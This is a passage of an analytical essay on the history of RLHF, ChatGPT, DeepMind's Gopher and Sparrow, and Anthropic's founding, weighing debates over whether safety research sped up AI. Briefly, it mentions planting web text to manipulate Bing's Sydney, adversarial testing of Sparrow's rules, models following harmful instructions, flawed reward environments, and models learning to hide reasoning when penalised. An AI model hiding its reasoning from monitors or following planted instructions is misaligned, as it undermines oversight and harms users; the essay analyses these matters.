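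OpenAI's alignment team still ran the project and described it as alignment research. It fit the usual definition, because the model had become better at doing what its users wanted. The team defended the work partly on the grounds that dealing with real customers showed them what failed and forced them to keep up with progress in machine learning. They acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

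Commercial priorities also affected the training. When a user asked for something harmful, the team told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. As a result, the models in most cases followed instructions even when this could do harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps the models' greatest limitation. InstructGPT wrote about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic.

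Training the final version took only 60 petaflop-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of what GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more for helpfulness on their customers' tasks than making a model a hundred times larger, and that spending on alignment was therefore a better investment than spending on size. They meant this as an argument for alignment research, but it could also serve as a commercial argument for RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues had already written in 2019 that their work mattered for both capability and safety.

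### RLHF after InstructGPT

Other researchers soon simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three alternatives. The one called DPO, from 2023, uses a neat piece of algebra. Since the best model under the penalty rule has probabilities proportional to ρ × exp(r / β), one can turn the equation round and read a score from the model's own probabilities:

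r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels because the preference formula depends only on differences between rewards. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Another method, KTO, uses a label for each output, desirable or undesirable, instead of comparisons.

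By 2025 and 2026, human preferences had become one source of reward among several. Anthropic's Constitutional AI lets a model make many of the comparisons, and laboratories now do a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. Human judgement still matters where no program can check the result, such as whether an explanation is clear. But for the checkable tasks, programmers are writing reward formulas again, and the old problem has returned, as in the faulty training environments that Kaplan linked to recent incidents.

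The harder problem was work that neither a program nor an unaided person can judge. The promised next step has delivered much less than RLHF did, though there were some early results. Ziegler and colleagues pointed to an experiment in which debate helped a system answer new kinds of questions when the debaters quoted from a text. In 2021 OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books, which people can't easily check without reading them. Ngo considers debate the only one of the proposals with substantial theoretical results, but he doesn't consider any of those results a significant insight. He broadly agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that iterated amplification hides the hard part of the problem in how the copies interact.

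Ngo mainly complains that the engineering departed from these proposals almost immediately. He sees little in the RLHF papers that a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done differently. For instance, Christiano's theory relied on the safety of imitating people, yet every paper added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

Sam Marks of Anthropic replies in the comments that researchers had to try the simple method first. If debate seemed to work, nobody could tell without results from plain RLHF whether the debate had helped or whether human labels alone would have done as well. This is a good defence of the experiments up to 2020, which were enough to provide that baseline. It is a weaker defence of InstructGPT, because a baseline is useful only if somebody makes the comparison, and Ngo knows of only those two short-lived attempts at OpenAI. Marks's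 example of a task that calls for better supervision is asking an AI to investigate an incident and write a report that accurately tells people what happened.

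## ChatGPT and the dispute over what RLHF caused

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Safety researchers have since argued about how much of that success came from RLHF, and therefore how much they sped up AI by developing it.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

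ChatGPT's closest ancestor was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described in December 2021. It used a text-only browser to answer questions, sending search queries, following links, scrolling through pages and collecting passages to support its answers. The team first trained it to imitate people doing the same task, then improved its answers with human feedback. It had to cite its sources so that people could more easily judge whether its answers were accurate.

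John Schulman's team at OpenAI built WebGPT in 2021. Richard Ngo, who joined the company that year, recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman argued for seeing it as an alignment project, roughly because models would be more honest if they could look things up. This was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. In its announcement, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *WebGPT*, OpenAI also referred to "more truthful AI". The safety interest predated the announcement. In the acknowledgements to *WebGPT* (2021), the team credited Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy.

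In the comments on Ngo's essay, Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, recalled telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was "obviously not a good theory of impact". He added that he did not work on WebGPT or ChatGPT at all, but the team thanked him for "working on future directions", so he was at least close to the project.

Gao had a point, because looking up facts makes a model more accurate but not necessarily more honest. A deceptive model could use a browser to find convincing quotations. The citations are a better justification because they help people check answers they couldn't otherwise judge, which is a small step towards supervising systems more knowledgeable than their supervisors.

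A researcher on the ChatGPT team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and training on human feedback, and Ngo understands that it also reused much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas from InstructGPT. The team left out the browsing, which was unreliable, so the product lacked the part of WebGPT with the best safety rationale. OpenAI hadn't invented browsing either, since Facebook researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT.

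Few people expected a chatbot to succeed. Google already had chatbots, but people used them for fun rather than practical work, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of Schulman's 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Facebook had just withdrawn its own bot, Galactica, after it made up research. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that OpenAI's team considered releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and that Schulman argued for keeping it general.

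Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so waiting would have delayed the public's first encounter with such an assistant by about three and a half months. Ngo doesn't remember whether the team gave a safety reason for launching when it did.

### Whether others would have done it

In January 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. (He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026.) He still believed researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone had put the simple solution, RLHF, into practice. His critics thought RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the most persistent critic and argued with him at length in the comments.

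Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He argued that in ChatGPT's case, Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman himself cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

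Habryka's better evidence was the delay between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, during which, he said, no other capabilities laboratory had set up its own RLHF system. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which helps his case. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI, and he wanted to see a team without that connection. DeepMind had a chatbot trained with RLHF by then, but Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model work on RLHF, led that project too.

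Christiano replied that his group had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done so once it did. This is plausible, but nobody knows how long they would have taken. Habryka also recalled an earlier version of the argument, though he said he might be misremembering it. In that version, Christiano doubted that a lack of RLHF was holding back commercial use, because if it were, capabilities researchers would already have been working on it. If Habryka remembers correctly, ChatGPT is evidence against that reasoning, since the obvious alternative explanation was that those researchers had missed an opportunity.

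A commenter pointed out that if RLHF was coming anyway, so were its benefits for alignment. Christiano answered that most scientific work matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner. That is a fair answer, but it means he also has to count the harm by how many days or months earlier dangerous systems arrive.

### Whether supervised training was enough

Christiano also argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was designed to talk directly to the public, it was easy to access, and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

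He based this partly on two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers, including outputs from its own models that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and been unimpressed, then found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day of its release. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying.

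OpenAI warned that its models might differ in their training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole improvement in this comparison. The comparison also doesn't measure the full effect of human feedback, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings. The InstructGPT study was better controlled, and there reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation alone. Ngo relies on a more dramatic result from that study, in which the small model beat GPT-3, but he has since conceded that training a model to please labellers may have inflated that result considerably.

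Habryka found new evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its search engine, Bing. Sydney gave users some fairly unhinged replies. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka concluded that this was the best a company could do without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable".

A participant in the thread agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and thought supervised training on highly rated answers could have done much better. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, though neither had been trained with RLHF. Sydney could search the web, so users could plant text online for it to find. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft used more supervised training and no RLHF, Sydney would still fail in much worse ways than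 ChatGPT.

Another commenter brought up Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Users seemed to like it, although it appeared to rely mostly on prompts and fine-tuning with role-play dialogue. The commenter couldn't rule out that the company also used RLHF. People who want entertainment will also put up with strange replies that would be unacceptable from a search engine.

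One participant suggested that RLHF has only a modest effect on the quality of a model's good answers, but a larger effect on how often it gives bad ones. This fits most of the evidence. Comparisons of the two davinci models mainly measured the quality of ordinary answers, while Sydney's users were often trying to make it misbehave. Companies care a lot about bad answers when they decide whether to release a model, as Facebook's withdrawal of Galactica shows. If so, Christiano was roughly right about quality, but Habryka was right that RLHF helped make a mass-market product possible. Sydney provides limited support because it is a single case, and the argument relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained it.

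### A small share of the effort

Christiano argued more generally that safety research should normally account for little of the progress in capabilities, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding people to the same problem brings diminishing returns. He accepted that the details of a particular case could show otherwise, but thought his critics mostly hadn't looked at them. Habryka replied that he had spent two years arguing about those details.

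The number of researchers is a poor guide to their influence, because a few can matter a great deal if they remove the one obstacle holding up a product. People worried about AI were also unusually likely to be working on large language models.

In a footnote that he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He did not consider this a major harm, because people were doing so little to reduce the risk in a typical week of 2018.

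Christiano conceded two points in the comments. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on Curie, a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked better at small scale. He also thought the strongest case for harm was that safety-motivated people had helped train language models at all. So even if he is right about RLHF, whether their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 did harm remains an open question.

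### From dollars to weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He listed other influences on investment, such as the transformer, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, and objected that if each had an effect that large, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained.

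A reply in the thread pointed out a mistake in this objection. When causes are independent, their variances add, not their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Habryka and Christiano came much closer to agreeing once Habryka explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of $10 billion, which is 2 to 5 per cent of that total. He guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole.

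Two per cent of a year's investment is about one week's worth, and 5 per cent is about two and a half weeks' worth. Because of diminishing returns, the extra money should buy somewhat less progress than those weeks would normally bring.

Habryka then argued that much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, and should count three to five times as much as other AI spending. That weighting makes the new money equivalent to $30–50 billion, or 6 to 25 per cent of the total. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. With both adjustments, he estimated that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks.

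| Assumption | Increase in effective investment | AGI arrives earlier by | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, for one year only | 2–5% | Less than 1 week | Christiano |
| $10 billion, as a lasting increase of the same proportion | 2–5% | 1–2 weeks | Christiano |
| The whole ChatGPT release | Not stated | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| Money counts three to five times as much | 6–25% | 3–10 weeks | Christiano's 1–2 weeks, multiplied by 3–5 |
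| The same, with a race between companies | Not stated | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |

The estimated percentage increase also depends on the level of investment it is measured against. One commenter thought the major companies could not spend money as fast as Habryka supposed, and guessed they would invest a combined $50 billion or so in 2023. If ChatGPT still added $10 billion, that would be an increase of 20 per cent. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing its growth figures.

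Investment has since grown enormously. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now have more capital expenditure than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production. An extra $10 billion in 2023 is small by comparison, but the growth alone doesn't show how much ChatGPT caused. Christiano expected that people would recognise language models' capabilities by the release of GPT-4, if not before.

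He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If annual investment doubles every year, and ChatGPT started the boom three and a half months before GPT-4 would have, then investment at any later date is about 22 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. That is several times the increase Christiano accepted. But if GPT-4 would have started an identical boom, ChatGPT can't have brought AGI forward by much more than those three and a half months, or 15 weeks, which is near the top of Habryka's range.

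That limit covers only the timing of the release. If GPT-4 also needed RLHF to be fit for the public, the release might have been delayed longer without it. The number of weeks also leaves out Habryka's main worry, that Google and Microsoft were now competing to build AGI. He considered both companies less careful than the existing laboratories and expected them to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought that large companies might welcome rules that held back smaller rivals, and that alarming products could increase public support for regulation.

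### The overhang argument

Finally, Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and then rushing to catch up when they realised their mistake. He made the same argument about scaling, saying he would much rather see transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. If companies could eventually afford $100 billion, they could still increase spending a hundredfold from $1 billion, but only tenfold from $10 billion.

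Defenders of this argument agree that speeding up AI now would bring AGI sooner, though people often misunderstand them as claiming it would delay AGI. They claim that progress would be slower at each level of capability, because AI would reach that level earlier, when less computing power existed to push it further. A commenter on Ngo's essay said this might be worth having because much alignment and policy work is easier when people have nearly dangerous systems to study, so it helps to spend as many months as possible at that stage.

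Suppose AI becomes nearly dangerous after five years if researchers push ahead, and fully dangerous three years later. If they hold back, it becomes nearly dangerous after eight years and fully dangerous two years after that. Holding back gives the world two more years in total, but one year less with nearly dangerous systems. Pushing ahead is better only if a year of work with those systems is worth more than three earlier years. Christiano believed that the great majority of effective safety work would happen at that stage, so he could accept this trade. He expected the overhang to cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

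Ngo objects that people have used the overhang argument to justify speeding up almost everything, including algorithms, investment, and public awareness of what AI can do. Each time, they assume that something else will limit progress later, but nothing will be left to limit it if safety researchers find reasons to accelerate every input. Ngo sees the argument's flexibility as a sign of rationalisation. He recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

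Hardware was always the most natural limit, because chip factories take years to build. By 2026, however, many safety researchers took seriously the possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods so fast that capabilities surge without any more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but thinks the idea destroys the case for reducing the overhang, because if AI can take off on existing chips, everyone who sped up its development to avoid a later jump was bringing that jump closer.

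A commenter replied that even a software-only singularity would go more slowly with fewer chips, so an early one would still be safer. This is logically correct, but it requires chips to be scarce at the time. Another commenter thought AI was more likely than not to start rapidly improving itself before companies had used up their room to expand, probably within the next two or three years, during the fastest growth in hardware spending. In that case, the attempts to use up the overhang came at almost the worst possible time. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who defends much of Christiano's record, also considers the overhang arguments "half-baked" in retrospect.

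An earlier start means less hardware if the stock of chips grows at the same pace whatever happens in AI. That was a reasonable assumption in 2018, when much of the demand for graphics chips came from video games and cryptocurrency, but it is a poor one for the years after ChatGPT, when success in AI became the main reason to build more chips. A popular product could then bring forward both the capabilities and the hardware, so that progress starts earlier but slows little or not at all later.

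## DeepMind: Shane Legg, Geoffrey Irving and the turn to language models

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had been warning about AGI since before the company existed. When ChatGPT came out, DeepMind already had an unreleased chatbot trained with RLHF.

On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), he ended by predicting that in the early 2020s many groups would be building AI modelled on the brain, some would get good enough results to be given the largest supercomputers, and nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe. The next year, Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, who became its chief executive.

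In a 2009 blog post, Legg proposed a way to fund safe AGI. As he understood it, the organisation now called MIRI wanted a single, centrally coordinated design that was provably correct, and he thought that relying on one design would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Safety ideas would develop in the background until one team got close to AGI, and the focus would then shift to making its design as safe as possible. In 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century, but he doubted that anyone could make something safe without knowing what it was or how it would work.

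This plan works only if somebody notices in time that a team is close and has the authority to change its priorities. Legg may not have had that authority by 2018, when Richard Ngo joined DeepMind. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Hassabis held almost all the executive power and that Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently set up two teams. One did technical safety research, and the other, a secretive team that some of Ngo's friends called the "danger team", aimed at AGI itself.

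Both had trouble recruiting, because few people at DeepMind took AGI so seriously. The AGI team trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds. For a while it was building a huge world called Gaia, where the systems would learn intelligence roughly as animals had evolved it, by hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

DeepMind had found it hard to recruit people for safety since its early days. Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the company's first safety hire, in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities research would hurt his career. Asked what AI progress would have looked like without DeepMind, Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities". He added that the field was much bigger than one company and that most of the advances would have come before long anyway.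 He also thought that DeepMind had made AGI safety more credible by always having a group working on it. Both effects are plausible, but he didn't claim to know which was larger.

### "Language Is Enough"

DeepMind's leaders were slow to recognize the importance of GPT-1 and GPT-2. Hassabis thought language was of limited value without grounding, a connection between words and experience of the world. Ngo remembers that the few people working on language around 2018 and 2019 did so in game-like worlds. He and Jan Leike, for instance, worked on training simulated characters to follow written instructions.

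Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. He argued that a model could learn a great deal about the world from text, without a real or simulated body, because the people who wrote the text had learned from physical experience, such as touching a stove, and their writing contains much of what they learned.

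*What just happened?* quotes a passage in which Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival tipped the balance at DeepMind. Irving, who also gave DeepMind its safety argument for language models, knew that OpenAI had built unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he warned his new colleagues that they had to do better. Mallaby describes a race that had begun without DeepMind realising it.

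Irving explained the safety argument to Filan (2022) in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He, Christiano and Amodei had turned to language at OpenAI to test safety methods that rely on conversation. He thought that aligning any powerful system would require language, whatever else the system did. Studying alignment in language models would let researchers work on the language problem without also having to solve robotics.

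Irving also told Filan it was fair to say that his work might accelerate AGI. His methods turn weak human signals into powerful behaviour, which makes AI more capable as well as helping people control it. He said he was "sort of forced into this kind of work, which has capability gains attached".

Irving's effect on DeepMind depends on what the company would have done without him when GPT-3 appeared, about seven months after he arrived. If it would have turned to language models then anyway, he gave it a head start of a few months. But the leaders of Google and Facebook held back until ChatGPT, and DeepMind might have done the same without someone who knew how OpenAI worked and had already made the case for language models. In that case, his head start could have been closer to two years.

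### Gopher

In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described a family of six models, from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, which they tested on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best published result from other language models on about 81 per cent of the tasks where one existed. Fortune (2021) reported that it was especially good at questions about specialised subjects.

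Like its predecessors, Gopher could be confidently wrong. In one conversation it named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open, gave the value of *e*^(iπ) + 1 as 2 (it is 0), and replied "No" when asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers.

DeepMind published its announcement, Rae, Irving and Weidinger's *Language modelling at scale* (2021), under the heading "Responsibility & Safety". In the paper itself, Rae and colleagues called the development of safe AI "a central motivation" for the work. They reasoned that debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all need models that can follow human discussion and reasoning, which was a reason to build highly capable ones. Irving is listed first among the people who wrote that part. He also helped design the model and worked on training it with less precise numbers to save memory, so he did both capabilities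 engineering and safety research on the project.

The results fitted this reasoning rather badly. Making the model larger helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language. It helped less with logic and mathematics, but a model meant to find flaws in arguments has to reason well. Anyone who accepted the safety case could take this as a reason to build an even more capable model.

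### Sparrow

Others took over the scaling, and Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that could look things up. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it on Chinchilla, Gopher's smaller and better successor (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They gave Chinchilla a handwritten prompt that showed a well-behaved assistant, then improved the model with RLHF.

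The team asked for feedback in a new way. A contractor who only picks the better of two answers may overlook a harmful remark in a helpful one. The team therefore wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, contractors picked the best of several replies. In another, they received one rule, tried to trick the chatbot into breaking it, and reported whether they had succeeded.

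The team trained two reward models on this feedback, one to predict which reply people would prefer and one to estimate whether a conversation had broken a given rule. Reinforcement learning used both. For each message, the best version of Sparrow then wrote eight candidate replies, four of them using text from Google searches, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score:

R = e^p / (e^p + e^a) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

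Here p is the reply's preference score, a is the average preference score, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply keeps one of the n rules. A reply with an average preference score that is certain to keep every rule scores 0.50. A reply with a preference score one point above average scores higher even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of keeping one of the 23 rules, provided it is certain to keep the rest. Its first factor is 0.73 and its second is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82, so it scores 0.60. The formula penalises replies that are likely to break rules, but a high enough preference score can outweigh the penalty.

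Contractors preferred Sparrow's replies to those of the model that had only been prompted. When they tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. When it cited evidence for a factual answer, they judged the answer plausible and the evidence sufficient 78 per cent of the time. Training on preferences alone made the replies more popular but led the chatbot to break more rules, so the separate feedback on rules was useful.

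Training didn't help with the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data on these, and Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a bad answer. On a social bias test with 11 categories, reinforcement learning increased bias in 10 when the question didn't contain enough information to answer. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules needed substantial work before anyone used them in a real product, and that the same method could enforce harmful rules just as easily.

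The Sparrow researchers had chosen conversation partly to gain experience for a more ambitious use of it, in which models would help people judge other models. They showed why people might need this help by describing their own discussion of one chat. A user had tried to flirt with Sparrow, and it replied that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher thought the chatbot had assumed the user's sex, a second pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed that the conversation was pretty good. Then another researcher noticed that Sparrow had failed to make clear that it had no gender. Experts who need several attempts to judge a few lines of chat will need far more help with a long piece of technical work. Two months before the Sparrow paper, Irving told Filan that he had not yet built a full debate system to provide that help.

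### What reached Gemini

After ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and the combined laboratory built Gemini, Google's current family of models. Ngo writes that Sparrow was important for Gemini's development, citing a remark about Sparrow by Hassabis, quoted in *What just happened?*. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but the team proved him wrong, and he concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

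This is good evidence that Sparrow changed the mind of the person who ran the merged laboratory. It doesn't show that any of Sparrow's rules, code or data went into Gemini, and by then everyone had learned the same lesson from ChatGPT. Sparrow's more likely contribution was the experience DeepMind's researchers gained from building it. Glaese and colleagues noted that Google's own chatbot, LaMDA, used supervised training and ranking instead of reinforcement learning. DeepMind already had a group that had made RLHF work on a large chatbot, which probably saved Google some months of catching up.

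### Whether language models were the safer route

Ngo also recalls people arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than DeepMind's usual approach, so speeding them up would be good for safety. That approach was to put an agent in a simulated world and reward it for success. The agent starts with no knowledge and learns whatever behaviour earns the reward. If it became very capable, it might pursue goals nobody had chosen, and it might think very differently from us. A language model first learns to predict what people write, so it acquires human concepts, including promising, cheating and harm, before anyone rewards it for anything. People can tell it what they want, and it can explain itself. The argument also assumes that the two approaches compete, so that progress on language models makes it less likely that the more dangerous one reaches AGI first.

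The part about starting points has held up well. Given only a handwritten prompt, Chinchilla rarely produced language that Glaese and colleagues considered harmful unless users provoked it. No comparable prompt exists for an agent that has learned only to hunt in Gaia.

The hope for readable reasoning has also partly come true. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write out their working before they answer, mostly in ordinary words, and people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. Legg had told Patel he wanted something similar, a system that reasons step by step about the ethics of its options while people check the reasoning. In a December 2023 talk, *System Two Safety*, he suggested that this obvious approach might be the best way to build a safe AGI. He thought it would be more robust than rewarding good behaviour, which he said had "some dangerous aspects". Patel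 observed that better reasoning would come with more powerful models anyway, and Legg agreed that it was partly a matter of capabilities.

Ngo objects that the people who called language models safer soon added reinforcement learning to them. He argues that anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF. Since safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all did so, he doubts that the argument was sincere. This seems too harsh on RLHF itself. Sparrow's training, like OpenAI's before it, penalised the model for moving far from the original model, and a small amount of reinforcement learning on top of human text is very different from learning everything by trial and error.

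The objection is much stronger against later systems. Reasoning models and the agents built on them get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The environments Anthropic uses for this, whose risks worry Kaplan, are in effect small simulated worlds. The field ended up combining the two approaches.

Legg's own theory made this easy to foresee. He told Patel that his doctoral work had drawn on a mathematical model of a general agent that adds search and a reward signal to an extremely good predictor. Once somebody has the predictor, he said, a very powerful general system is "just sort of another step". Hassabis has also discussed with Patel how to add the kind of training behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to language models. On this view, language models were the part that agents trained by reward needed in order to work, rather than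 an alternative to them.

The assumption of a race between the two approaches also looks weak. Gaia had failed, and there is little sign that agents trained from scratch were about to reach AGI. If they were still many years from it, the push for language models prevented no imminent danger and brought forward the date at which powerful agents of any kind became possible. It also left the other approach open. In Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language*, Raia Hadsell, a research vice-president at DeepMind, complains that the field treats language as all that matters, and argues for models that also learn from synthetic worlds and physical movement.

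A more modest version of the argument still holds. If developers are going to use heavy reinforcement learning anyway, it is probably safer to start from a model that has learned from people and reasons in words. But that advantage lasts only while the words accurately record how the model reached its answer. Rewarding correct answers does not specifically train a model to keep that record accurate, and if developers also penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave it out.

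## Anthropic: from holding back a chatbot to leading the frontier

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei had argued for building the largest language model first and using the lead to make it safe. He and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In 2022 they built a chatbot but held it back, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. By late 2026 Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the world and more revenue than OpenAI.

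### Leaving OpenAI

The table adds Benjamin Mann, another co-founder, to the seven people named at the start. The last column covers Anthropic's 2021 paper on building an assistant.

| Founder | Earlier work | Part in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Ran safety research at OpenAI, then all research; led GPT-3 | Advice |
| Daniela Amodei | Managed safety and policy staff at OpenAI | Thanked for support |
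| Jared Kaplan | Physicist; co-led the scaling laws paper | Conceived and led the project |
| Sam McCandlish | Co-led the scaling laws paper | Led the training of the language models |
| Tom Brown | First-named author of the GPT-3 paper | Led work on training efficiently across many chips |
| Benjamin Mann | Second-named author of the GPT-3 paper | Built most of the interface for human feedback; led data collection |
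| Chris Olah | Studied how neural networks compute their outputs | Advice |
| Jack Clark | Policy director at OpenAI | Advice |

Amodei's own explanation emphasizes ideas. He told Fortune in 2023 that more compute doesn't determine what a model's values should be, and that the people who believed in both scaling and alignment trusted one another. In June 2026 he still declined to argue about who left what. Business Today (2026) quotes him as "completely at peace" with the two companies going their own ways, and content to let the market and public opinion judge.

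Journalists tell a more personal story. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, interviewed current and former employees of both companies and traced the tension to a San Francisco group house where the Amodeis lived in 2016. The Decoder, summarising the same reporting, says that Dario Amodei tried to limit Greg Brockman's influence over the GPT models and often felt sidelined, for instance when colleagues left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Karen Hao reports that some of the group thought Sam Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting dissenters believe they had a say.

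These explanations are compatible. Anyone who thinks a chief executive can't be trusted with decisions about dangerous models has a safety reason to want control. But a group that only wanted to do safety research could have founded a small institute, and this one wanted to train frontier models. One person who left told Hao that they were "on a clock", because the founders' own scaling laws implied that competing would cost more every year.

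### Building an assistant in order to align it

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that most alignment research had dealt with specialised systems, parts of the problem or theory, and that this had been justified by the lack of a capable general system to study. Large language models now provided one, so the researchers proposed aligning a general assistant directly.

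Anthropic first trained language models with up to 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The largest, which it trained within its first year, would have needed about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, some 40 per cent of GPT-3's compute. The team then placed a 4,600-word text before each user's request. The text contained 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, and the model continued in the same manner. It often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations showed a refusal. Next, the team used context distillation, which trained the model to give the same probabilities without the text as it had given with it.

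They also compared two ways for a model to learn from people, by imitating good answers or by learning to rank better answers above worse ones. Ranking did much better where quality varies by degree, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. Any developer can use this result to decide where human comparisons are worth paying for. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that such findings might improve capabilities "without regard for safety".

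In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing assistants to have something to make safe, rather than making existing ones safer. He finds it absurd to call building Claude's predecessor a direct attack on alignment. He is right about the order of events, but Anthropic's paper probably didn't bring assistants much closer. Turning a language model into a rough assistant took little more than a prompt, and OpenAI was already training InstructGPT on its customers' requests. Anthropic had a larger effect on capabilities by becoming a second company with the staff and software to train large language models.

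### The alignment bonus

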